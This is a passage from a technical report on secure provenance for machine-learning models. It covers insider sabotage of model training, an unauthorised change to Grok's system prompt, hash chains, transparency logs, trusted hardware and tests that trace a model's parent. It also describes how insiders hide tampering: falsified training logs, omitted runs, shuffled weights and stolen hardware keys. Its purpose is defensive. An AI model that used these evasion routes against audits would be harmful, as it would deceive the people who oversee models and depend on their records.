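Securely recording every change to ordinary documents slowed typical work by only 1 to 13 per cent. *Preventing history forgery with secure provenance* (2009), the journal version, reports a slowdown of 12 to 16 per cent when the system also records every time someone reads a file.

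In this early work, Hasan and colleagues did not try to prevent the removal of a whole history, partly because they assumed buyers would find a cow with no record "highly suspect". That assumption fits machine learning poorly. Most models on Hugging Face name no training dataset, so a missing history is normal there, and an insider with something to hide may be able to leave out the record without forging anything.

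### Interference with training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that the company confirmed the dismissal that October. ByteDance also called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated".

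The company then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with a research project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the team shared its resources. The intern denied any involvement at that time.

A court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. Bloomberg saw the judgment, according to *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The site reported on 13 October 2026 that the court had rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, and that ByteDance had appealed.

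In a podcast interview released in October 2026, the intern admitted to part of what ByteDance alleged: using a program written with GPT to stall or stop another intern's training jobs about five times in ten days. This interfered with the making of a model but did not involve a false record.

Former colleagues allege much more. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that they published a statement in which five people testified under their own names. They say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024 and affected two projects, and that the training logs showed normal values while someone was altering the run. 凤凰网 reports their claim that the intern passed off a publicly available image model as the team's own in an internal demonstration. According to the technology news service 快科技 (October 2026), they also say a program restored the modification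 dates of files after replacing them, which would have made the files look untouched. 快科技 stresses that these are one side's claims.

If the colleagues are right, the intern falsified several kinds of record but missed the login records. They say that on 30 July they found altered code on one machine by chance, and that the login records showed only the machine's owner and the intern had ever logged in to it. The next day, by their account, the team found suspicious code in the intern's personal folder. The login records would have been useful because they did not come from the training program that someone had tampered with.

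快科技 relays the colleagues' account of a project that kept failing until its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of published weights from Hugging Face. The team found only afterwards that someone had altered the copy in their shared folder. They could have found this at the start by comparing that copy's hash with the published file's, even without knowing who had changed it.

### The deletion of 89 terabytes in Beijing

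An engineer at a Beijing technology company deleted another department's models and training data in September 2024. *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (华龙网, 2026) reprints a detailed account of the case from the newspaper of China's prosecutors.

The company had been moving its data to a new group of servers. It told the engineer's department three times to transfer its files, and said staff would then no longer be allowed to use the old servers. But the engineer's old password still worked. On 3 September the engineer logged in, opened a folder belonging to the department that developed AI for games, entered a command to delete everything in it and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes of data, including models that generate 3D objects from text. That department stopped all development and spent nearly 20 days recovering most of the data.

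In March 2026 a court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered about 204,000 yuan in compensation. An appeal failed in June. 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), citing China's top prosecutors' office, describes the case as Beijing's first criminal one over damage to an AI model.

The engineer destroyed artifacts, and nobody has alleged any falsified records. Destroying artifacts can still make an honest provenance record useless. If the vendor in the hospital example lost the 92,000 patient records, it would still have their hash, but an auditor would have no data to check against it.

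The company's operations staff traced the command to the engineer's computer and stopped it, but this did not establish why the engineer had entered it. The engineer claimed to have thought the old servers were no longer in use. Prosecutors disproved this with messages from the engineer's phone, which showed an arrangement to train models for an outsider on the company's computers. They concluded that the engineer had deleted the files to make room for this private work. The messages also mentioned a colleague who had lost their job for something similar, so the engineer knew the risk.

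### Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans when asked about other subjects. xAI blamed a change to the system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that the "unauthorized modification" was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and that someone had circumvented the usual review of such changes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates the change to 14 May and notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

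By this account, someone altered an artifact, and xAI did not allege that anyone had falsified a record. The exact time suggests that the company had a log of the change. But *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* notes that xAI did not disclose who was responsible or how they did it.

The statement is authentic, since xAI published it, but outsiders can't check whether it is accurate or complete. A company in this position has an interest in blaming one employee instead of its own policy. That gives an auditor a reason to ask for the log, though it isn't evidence that xAI's explanation is false.

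xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can review the changes. This should make it harder to alter the public version unnoticed. An auditor would still need some way to confirm that the published instructions are the ones Grok receives.

### Access controls

A company may already limit who can change its files and records, which is worth doing, but people got round the rules at both the Beijing company and xAI. The Beijing company had told staff that their access would end but did not block the engineer's password, and xAI's review process did not stop the change.

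Better access controls could have prevented both incidents, but they only restrict who can write an entry and can't ensure that it is true. If the contractor authorises one employee to describe the cleaning, that employee can still describe it falsely. The administrators who set the controls can usually change them too. Access controls may help an auditor mainly by shortening the list of suspects. In the ByteDance colleagues' account, the login records reduced it to two people.

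### Separation of duties

Companies can also have one person carry out a step and another check and approve the record of it. This safeguard is weaker when the two share a manager and a deadline, as colleagues do, because their decisions are less likely to be independent. If each would go along with a false entry 5 per cent of the time, and their decisions were independent, both would do so 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second person instead went along with half of the false entries the first accepted, the figure would rise to 2.5 per cent.

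The check is stronger when the two people work for organisations with opposing interests. A vendor paying for 92,000 usable patient records has good reason to count them. Hasan and colleagues showed that the check can still fail when organisations collude. Suppose the contractor sends the cleaned data to a labelling company, which sends it on to the vendor. The contractor and the vendor could together delete the labelling company's entry and pretend that the data passed directly between them. Hasan and colleagues say that technical means alone cannot prevent this. However, once an honest clinic has added its own entry to the end of the history, their system would expose the deletion at the next audit. An earlier independent entry therefore leaves the others less time to agree on a false history.

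### Legal penalties

The threat of punishment can improve records. Hasan and colleagues give the example of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which sets prison terms for company officers who issue incorrect financial statements. They say the law made officers very interested in tracing where the figures in their reports came from.

But a court needs evidence of who did what, and often why, and much of that evidence has to come from records. The Beijing prosecutors were fortunate that the engineer had discussed the private work in messages. In the ByteDance case, the first court awarded one sixteenth of the damages the company claimed, and the case was still under appeal more than two years after the dismissal. As reported, neither judgment punished anyone for falsifying a record, so the two cases tell us little about how well the law deters falsification.

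A penalty also deters people only if they expect to be caught. A contractor who faces a fine of 1 million yuan but thinks the chance of being caught is 10 per cent has an expected loss of 100,000 yuan, and might accept that risk to keep a more valuable contract. Doubling the chance of being caught would raise the expected loss as much as doubling the fine. Very heavy penalties can make records worse, because an engineer who accidentally deletes the wrong rows has more to lose by recording the mistake.

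## How records are made tamper-evident

An insider may still be able to change an entry in a tamper-evident record, but an outsider can detect the change, much as a buyer can see whether someone has broken the seal on a medicine bottle. The usual design links signed statements by their hashes and gives people outside the organisation enough information to notice if someone rewrites them.

### Signed statements

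The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper whose editors work at Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, describes three kinds of signed claim about a model. In the hospital example, the vendor could make all of them:

- Integrity: "The model we released has this hash."
- Provenance: "We made it by fine-tuning this base model on these 92,000 records."
- Property: "It scored 91 per cent on this test."

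Anyone who relies on a claim has to decide whether to trust the signer, and then check the signature. If the claim later turns out to be false, they can stop trusting that signer. The signature also makes it hard for the signer to deny having made the claim.

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. If each file had its own signature, someone could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends one signed manifest that lists the hash of every file. A user can then check just the files they use.

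The paper also recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. If the vendor signs at both points, a difference between the hashes shows that the model changed in between.

Checking a large model takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards. They argue that users should ideally check a model every time they load it, because an insider can replace a file after the first check. Their software computes the hashes on the graphics processor that will run the model, which made checks up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor.

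### Hash chains

A signature on a single statement doesn't prevent its author from replacing it. A year after the cleaning, the contractor could write a new entry, give it the old date, sign it and delete the original. A hash chain makes this harder, because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

```
record 1           record 2           record 3           record 4
collection         cleaning           fine-tuning        clinic's test
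               <-- hash of 1      <-- hash of 2      <-- hash of 3
```

If someone changes record 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 3. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a program that keeps such a chain. In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, deleted, inserted or reordered records, and the program detected every change. This result follows from the design, as Nakrani points out, so the trials mainly show that the program has no obvious faults. Adding a record took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 records took 1.2 seconds.

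However, someone who controls the whole file can still change record 2 and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will pass the check. If the vendor and the clinic signed records 3 and 4, the contractor couldn't do this without their keys. But a company that keeps all its own records has all the keys it needs to rewrite the chain.

Nakrani's remedy is to deposit the latest hash somewhere outside the company's control, which the program doesn't yet do. If the clinic's auditor wrote down the hash of record 4 on the day of the test, a rewritten chain would end in a different hash. The auditor has to keep only 64 characters, however long the chain is.

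### A Merkle tree with four records

To check one entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. A program hashes each record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this step until only one hash, the root, remains.

A real hash is too long to calculate by hand, but a toy version shows how the tree works. Suppose that each record contains one number, and that its hash is the remainder after dividing that number by 97. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, add the results, and again take the remainder after dividing by 97. The four records are:

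1. The hospital network collected 100,000 patient records.
2. The contractor deleted 6,400 records from group B.
3. The vendor trained on 92,000 records.
4. The clinic tested the model on 1,000 patients.

```
                        56  (root)
                     /      \
                  /            \
               66                88
             /    \            /    \
           90      95        44      30
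           |       |         |       |
       100,000   6,400    92,000   1,000
       record 1  record 2 record 3 record 4

left pair:   3×90 + 5×95 = 745,  remainder 66
right pair:  3×44 + 5×30 = 282,  remainder 88
root:        3×66 + 5×88 = 638,  remainder 56
```

Suppose someone at the vendor changes 6,400 to 1,600. The hash of record 2 becomes 48, the hash of the left pair becomes 25 and the root becomes 30. Anyone who kept the old root, 56, can tell that something has changed.

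The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so it is easy to cheat. An insider who changed 6,400 to 6,303 would get the same root. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the log's operator gives the auditor the record and two hashes, 90 and 88. The auditor hashes the record to get 95, combines that with 90 to get 66, and combines 66 with 88 to get 56. If 56 is the published root, the record is in the tree. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records, so the contractor's entry can stay hidden from people checking the vendor's.

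Each extra level doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof:

```
hashes in the proof = log₂(number of records)

            4 records  ->   2 hashes
        1,024 records  ->  10 hashes
    1,048,576 records  ->  20 hashes
```

A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the proof for one record among more than a million needs only 640 bytes of hashes.

### Logs and witnesses

A transparency log is an append-only list of statements, usually arranged in a Merkle tree. The operator signs and publishes a new root as the list grows, and can give a short proof that every statement under an old root is still there, in the same order, under the new one. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the technique from early work on time-stamping documents to Certificate Transparency, which applied it across the internet to log the certificates that websites use to prove their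 identity.

The operator could still cheat by keeping two lists and showing them to different readers, as a hub administrator could show the vendor and the clinic's auditor different versions of a page. Each list would have its own root and pass every check, so readers would notice only if they compared roots.

Independent witnesses make that comparison for them. Each witness remembers the last root it saw, and signs a new one only after checking the proof that the new list extends the old. Readers reject any root that too few witnesses have signed. Suppose that there are n witnesses and that readers require k signatures. To support two conflicting lists, the operator needs two sets of k signatures, and those sets must share at least 2k − n witnesses. The shared witnesses would have to sign both lists, which an honest witness won't do. With five witnesses:

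| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses the operator needs | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from four of the five witnesses is a reasonable compromise, because the operator would need three accomplices and the log would still work if one witness went offline. The witnesses need different employers, since witnesses from five departments of the vendor would offer little protection against its managers.

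Witnesses check only that new entries are added to the list without changing or removing old ones, so they don't need to understand or even see the entries. Somebody else has to read the entries to catch false statements. If a thief signs a false statement with the contractor's key and logs it, the contractor can find it only by checking the log for statements it didn't make.

### Model signing, Sigstore, in-toto and SLSA

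Engineers designed most of the working systems for ordinary software and have since begun to adapt them to models. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, survey several of them:

| System | What it contributes | Use with models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A signed manifest of a model's files | NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 |
| Sigstore | Short-lived signing certificates and a public log | Model Signing supports its certificates; Atlas extends its log |
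| in-toto | A format for signed statements, and rules about who must carry out which step | Model Signing uses its format |
| SLSA | Levels of protection for the process that builds a file, and a format for recording that process | Some early use for fine-tuning |

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing project accepts both traditional signing keys, which a company may keep for years, and short-lived certificates from Sigstore. An engineer gets a Sigstore certificate by logging in with an existing account. The engineer then has no long-lived key that could be stolen, although someone who takes over the account can still sign models as the engineer.

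In-toto does more than the others to expose missing steps. Before work begins, the project owner lists the required steps, their order and who may carry out each one. The hospital network could require data cleaning by the contractor, then a check by a second doctor, then model training by the vendor. If nobody had signed for the doctor's check, the model would fail verification, even if every other record was valid.

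NVIDIA's catalogue is the clearest evidence that signing can work on a large scale. The Coalition for Secure AI calls it the first major model hub to offer signing, in a paper that an NVIDIA employee helped to edit. The paper includes no figure for how many users check the signatures, which give no protection unless someone checks them.

The coalition also defines three levels of maturity, from signatures on finished files to signed records of how developers made a model. NVIDIA's signatures reach at least the first level. They let the clinic confirm that it has the file NVIDIA released, but they don't show what data NVIDIA used to make it. In September 2025 the Model Signing project still listed signed provenance statements as a goal for future releases.

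### Shared ledgers

In a shared ledger, several organisations keep copies of the same list and follow agreed rules for adding to it, so they don't have to trust one operator. *Promoting Distributed Trust in Machine Learning and Computational Simulation* (Bore, Raman and colleagues, 2018) describes a ledger built at IBM for malaria researchers, who often rely on simulations run by others. Before a result enters the ledger, several participants repeat the calculation and reject the result if it differs too much from theirs.

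This design tests whether an entry is accurate, which a log does not do. In a trial with 144 worker programs, Bore and colleagues added errors to a tenth of the sources of results. When the errors strongly favoured bed nets over indoor spraying, the faulty sources had clearly more results rejected than the honest ones. When the errors were random, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The number of repeated calculations rose sharply as the participants demanded closer agreement. Repeating a simulation may be affordable, but repeating the training of a large model would cost about as much as the original training.

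In *Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets*, Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli (2020) proposed recording provenance on Ethereum, a public blockchain that thousands of computers maintain. They modelled a real project at the Technical University of Munich that trains models to recognise the stages of an operation, and calculated that recording the project's datasets, algorithms and models would cost less than $3 in fees. Their design encrypts the data but leaves the descriptions of every dataset and model public. They tested it only on a local network.

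*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) adds a second signature by having both the provider and the recipient sign a dataset's hash on delivery. If the contractor and the vendor did this with the 92,000 patient records, the contractor couldn't later show an auditor a better file and claim to have delivered it, and the vendor couldn't claim to have received a worse one. A full round of four records, from preparing the data to passing on a model trained on it, would cost about $13 on Ethereum, or about 13 cents on a rollup, a network that bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum.

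The designs differ mainly in who would have to cooperate to rewrite the past:

| Design | Who could change an old entry unnoticed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that one company keeps | The company alone | Microseconds per entry |
| Log with five witnesses, four of whom must sign | The operator and three witnesses | A few signatures for each new root |
| Ledger that several organisations share | All the organisations that keep copies | Running the copies, and repeating calculations if the rules require it |
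| Public blockchain | A large share of the network | $0.13 to $13 per round in Attestream |

None of these arrangements prevents an author from entering a false statement in the first place. If the contractor and the vendor collude, they can both sign the hash of the wrong file.

For provenance records, a log with witnesses offers most of the protection of a shared ledger and is simpler. The five organisations in the hospital example could act as witnesses for one another. A ledger makes more sense when they can't agree on an operator, or when they are willing to check one another's results before accepting them. Cost is a smaller obstacle than secrecy. At Attestream's prices, registering a derived artifact on Ethereum costs about $3.54, so registering all 681 artifacts in the ancestry of OLMo 3 would cost about $2,400. A company that trains models could easily afford that, but it might not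 want everyone to see the list.

### How Atlas records a training run

All these designs protect a statement after someone has made it. If the vendor signs its own account of a training run, an auditor still has only the vendor's word for what happened. A trusted execution environment can provide evidence from the computer instead. It is a protected area of a processor where other software, including the operating system, can't interfere with a program. The processor can sign a statement that contains the program's hash, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. An auditor who knows which program has that hash can then tell what ran.

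Spoczynski and colleagues, who work at Intel Labs, combine this hardware with signing, chaining and logging. If the vendor in the hospital example fine-tuned its model on a rented computer, Atlas would work as follows:

1. **Measure.** Atlas hashes the base model, the 92,000 patient records and the settings, and compares them with the expected values in a log. The processor measures the computer's firmware and software.
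2. **Run.** The training program runs inside the protected area, while Atlas keeps track of changes to the weights and settings.
3. **Sign.** At the end, Atlas lists the hashes of everything that went in and came out, adds the measurements of the computer, and signs the list with a key that the protected area generated.
4. **Chain.** The signed statement includes the hash of the statement that came with each input, such as the contractor's account of the cleaning.
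5. **Log.** Atlas adds the statement to a Merkle tree in a transparency log.

The clinic's auditor can check the signatures, confirm that the expected program ran in a protected area, and follow the chain back as far as necessary.

The design assumes that cloud companies, model hubs and the makers of models and datasets may all be dishonest. It requires trust in the log's operator, the people who verify the records, the model's users, the hardware and the system that issues keys. Witnesses could reduce the need to trust the log's operator. The design does not address physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or memory use.

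Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning two fairly small kinds of model, a version of the language model BERT and a program that ranks search results. Training took less than 8 per cent longer in every test. They call these tests preliminary and plan more extensive ones. They argue that Atlas is secure based on its design, and don't report any attempts to defeat it. In the prototype, the software that checks the records is part of the component that collects them, but an auditor would want to run the check independently. They leave training on many machines at once, which is normal for large models, to future work.

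### Property cards and the TPM demonstration

An auditor often wants to know a fact about a medical dataset without seeing patients' records. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) use trusted execution environments to produce what they call verifiable property cards. A short program inside the environment measures a property, such as the share of women in a dataset or a model's accuracy on a test. The processor then signs the result together with the hashes of the data and the model.

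The contractor could use such a program to count group B's patients before and after cleaning. The auditor would receive the figures 20,000 and 13,600, with evidence that the program had calculated them from files with particular hashes. The patient records would stay on the contractor's computer.

In Duddu and colleagues' tests of Laminator, measuring and signing added at most about 2 per cent to the time needed to analyse a dataset, and at most 0.35 per cent to the time needed to train or test a model. The largest model tested had only 14.7 million parameters. The percentages exclude any slowdown from using the protected area, because the baseline was the same work already running there. Spoczynski and colleagues cite a separate test in which such protection slowed language models like Llama 2 by less than 10 per cent.

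Signing individual predictions added much more time in relative terms. For the smallest model, a prediction took 0.75 milliseconds and producing the signed statement added nearly 30 milliseconds. Duddu and colleagues reduced the extra time to 0.88 milliseconds by using the processor to certify an ordinary key once, then signing each prediction with that key.

A card shows which program produced an answer, but Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the program may contain a mistake. It would also count invented patients as if they were real. The researchers therefore rely on outside organisations to certify where a dataset came from and which programs an auditor should trust.

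*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security. The demonstration uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. When the computer starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and important system files. It then ties the training data and code to the resulting weights. Unlike many protected computing environments at the time, this method worked with graphics processors.

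Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use the system to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. This claim goes further than the evidence, because the hashes would match even if the approved data were poisoned, and they say the project has yet to address how to detect poisoned models and datasets. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's cloud service, and nobody outside the project had audited it. It also used virtual TPMs, which are normally part of the cloud company's own software, so it offers less protection against the cloud company than against its customers.

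### When an insider owns the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. Some of these keys, taken from fully updated machines, are used to sign statements about which program ran. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could also use such keys to bypass Nvidia's protection for graphics processors and run AI programs without any protection.

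Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that Battering RAM and Wiretap, two attacks announced a month earlier, worked only on computers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on current ones. The attacker needs physical access to the computer and control of its operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change the company's position that its technology doesn't protect against physical attacks of this type.

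Spoczynski and colleagues list dishonest staff at cloud companies among the threats they want to stop, but they exclude physical attacks. That exclusion would be reasonable if only intruders had physical access. However, a cloud operator owns the building, the computers and the software that manages them, so its staff may already have everything such an attack requires. With a stolen key, they could sign a statement that a training run took place in a protected area when it didn't. Atlas would accept the statement, chain it to the others and log it.

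The strength of evidence from trusted hardware depends on who has physical access to the machine. A statement signed by the processor is still strong evidence when the auditor distrusts the vendor, provided the vendor rents the computers from a company with no stake in the result. It is much weaker if the vendor owns the computers, as some large AI companies do. The auditor could then ask for important runs to take place in another company's data centre.

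A log limits the damage from a stolen key. Statements that entered the log before the theft remain as credible as they were, because the thief can't insert new ones among them. But the auditor has to know roughly when the theft happened.

### Steps that nobody records

Spoczynski and colleagues say that Atlas makes it possible to detect undeclared dependencies and "intentional omissions". Whether an omission can be detected depends on where it takes place. Three things that someone in the hospital example might want to hide illustrate this.

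An engineer at the vendor could add 20,000 synthetic patient notes to the training data and leave them out of the description. Atlas hashes every artifact that enters the run, so the notes would still appear in the record. This is an improvement on a record that people write by hand.

The contractor could delete 8,000 records on its own computer and present the remaining 92,000 as the complete original. Atlas would correctly record the hash of the smaller file. An auditor could still notice the gap if the hospital network had logged the hash of the 100,000 original records, because no signed step would link the two files. The auditor would also need a rule that rejects any file without a complete chain of signed steps. If the contractor had collected the data itself, there would be no earlier hash to expose the deletion.

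A vendor could train 40 candidate models and log only 3. Those 3 records could be complete and accurate without revealing the other 37 models. To find the missing models, an auditor would have to require a record of every run and count the runs independently, for example from the cloud company's bills.

Atlas can detect omissions within a run and some omissions between steps, but only if a rule specifies which records should exist. Spoczynski and colleagues don't report a test in which anyone tried to hide a step.

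Such rules can also include penalties for people who ignore them. In Attestream, recipients stop receiving data unless they register a model trained on the latest delivery by an agreed deadline. As Oda acknowledges, a recipient could register a meaningless hash instead and continue receiving data. The rule therefore doesn't ensure that the record is true, but the provider can use the record as evidence if a later inspection shows that no such model exists.

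Automatic recording leaves gaps even when nobody is hiding anything. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system records what AI agents do as they carry out tasks on a computer. In ten test scenarios, it captured every expected call to a model or outside tool in one standard format, but only about 65 per cent of all the kinds of evidence that the scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some types of event. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering in the tests, but a record that passes its tamper checks can still lack about a third of the kinds of evidence it should contain.

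Signing keys remain a weak point throughout. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Dividing the work among companies helps. For example, one company could run the training, another could operate the log, and several others could act as witnesses. A dishonest engineer at the vendor could still record a false reason for choosing a data-cleaning rule, and the log would preserve it unchanged.

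The mechanisms contribute in different ways to authenticity, integrity, completeness and accuracy:

| Mechanism | Authenticity | Integrity | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes, while the key is safe | Yes, but the signer can replace the whole statement | No | No |
| Hash chain | Only with signatures | Yes, if an outsider keeps a recent hash | Reveals deleted entries, but not steps that nobody recorded | No |
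| Transparency log with witnesses | Helps owners notice misuse of their keys | Yes, unless the operator and enough witnesses collude | Reveals deleted entries, but not steps that nobody recorded | No |
| Rule about required steps, as in in-toto | Checks that the right person signed | Only with signatures | Yes, for the steps that the rule names | No |
| Shared ledger | Yes, and from both sides if giver and receiver sign | Yes, unless enough participants collude | Only if the rules require a record | Partly, if participants repeat the work or have opposing interests |
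| Trusted execution environment | Identifies the program and the type of hardware | Protects the run, except against physical and some other hardware attacks | Covers what enters and leaves the run | Covers what the program calculated, but not whether the data are genuine |

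## Checking a record against the model itself

An auditor who doubts a vendor's record can also examine the model. Training leaves traces in a model's weights and answers, and the vendor has much less control over those traces than over the record. If the record lists one base model and the weights match another, the record is wrong.

An auditor could test three of the vendor's claims against the model itself: that it descends from a certain base model, that the vendor trained it on the 92,000 patient records, and that a training run with certain settings produced the delivered weights. Each claim needs a different kind of test, and the tests of descent are the most mature.

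### Comparing answers with those of a suspected parent

Fine-tuning is cheap because it keeps most of what the base model has learned. A fine-tuned model therefore tends to go on giving many of its parent's answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a test that doesn't require the weights:

1. Write a set of short random prompts that many different words could follow. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".
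2. Get the next token from the suspect model, the suspected parent and several unrelated models, which serve as controls.
3. Count how often the suspect model agrees with each of the others.
4. Accept the suspected parent only if the suspect model agrees with it significantly more often than with every control.

The controls are necessary because no fixed rate of agreement proves descent. Suppose that the clinic's model gives the same token as the base model on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest control on 410. The test compares the two rates, using their average, 0.465:

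```
                   0.52 − 0.41
z = ---------------------------------------- ≈ 4.9
    √[0.465 × 0.535 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)]
```

If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tests. With ten controls, the auditor would make ten comparisons and use a stricter threshold so that the extra comparisons don't raise the risk of a false alarm.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it identified were correct, and it found the parents of 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. With more prompts, it found more parents but also produced more errors, because it picked up weak similarities that had other causes.

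The choice of controls made a bigger difference. With only four random controls, 55 per cent of the named parents were correct among general-purpose models, but fewer than 10 per cent were correct in a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. Two medical models may agree only because both were trained on medical text, so the clinic's auditor should include unrelated medical models among the controls.

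Most of the models in these benchmarks had a parent to find, but an investigator tracing a compromised base model has to allow for how rare its descendants are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 models tested descend from the compromised one, and the test finds 85 per cent of the descendants and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 85 descendants and about 50 other models, so more than a third of the warnings would be false. A list of about 135 models is still short enough to check by other means, and it could include models like the reseller's, whose 12 clinics had no record linking them to the base model.

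Later methods extract more information from each model's answers. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) measured how rewording a question shifts the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. They identified the correct parent for all 22 models with a documented one. Telling a parent from its close relatives was harder, as the true parent scored higher than another member of the same family only about 90 per cent of the time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports using single-token answers to place 59.5 per cent of 163 models in the correct family, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance.

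When several related models look alike, the evidence may support only a shortlist of possible sources. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a small set of candidates, with a preset level of confidence that it includes all the true sources. This suits an investigator who would rather check a few extra models than miss a true source.

The maker of the base model could run a different test, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which gives exact probabilities of a false alarm but requires the maker's training data. The maker could run it privately, but an outside auditor would then have to trust the maker's result.

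### Comparing weights

An auditor who can obtain the weights has much stronger evidence. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Developers set the units' weights to random numbers before training, so if two developers start separately, unit 1 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 1 in the other than to resemble unit 500. But if one developer fine-tunes the other's model, each unit usually still resembles the unit in the same position in the original.

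Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a test on this fact in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their program pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. With five units, two unrelated models would match in perfect order by chance once in 120 times. With thousands of units, a close match by chance is so unlikely that, for some pairs of related models, its probability was below the smallest number the computer could store.

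The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

The test still worked after heavy fine-tuning. One of the 21 models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens on top of Llama 2's own training, which was 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. Even if every patient record in the hospital example were 2,048 tokens long, one pass through all 92,000 would be about 188 million tokens, roughly a four-thousandth of Llemma's additional training, so the vendor would be very unlikely to erase the traces of its base model by accident.

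Answers were less reliable evidence of descent for the same models. By one common measure, Code Llama's answers differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the answers of two unrelated models did. Nikolić and colleagues used a different measure and added controls, so this finding doesn't contradict theirs, but it is a reason to ask for the weights.

Some methods wrongly classify models as sharing an ancestor because their training data is similar. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that several earlier fingerprinting methods largely tracked the kind of text a model had trained on. The paper's own method uses traces of the random starting values, and it identified the right ancestor even after further training on very different text. To check for the same error, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starting values, and their tests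 correctly classified the two as unrelated.

A vendor who wanted to hide the base model could shuffle the units after training. The model would work as before, but the order of its units would no longer match the base model's. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that uses two sets of each unit's weights, which a vendor would have to shuffle together to keep the model working. The program pairs up the units twice, once from each set, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it did not give an unusual number of false alarms on 141 pairs of unrelated models, and it still recognised a related model after the researchers had retrained any one of its 32 main processing layers from scratch. It can also find borrowed parts, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

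A positive result shows that two models share a random starting point. It doesn't show which came first, since two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor would also test positive. It also doesn't identify the version, since descendants of the clean February file and the backdoored March file from the earlier example would both match. An investigator would still need the recorded hash. Zhu and colleagues also count a model as independent if its developer trained it from scratch on another model's answers, so a vendor could copy much of a model's behaviour this way without the test detecting it.

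### Whether the vendor used certain data

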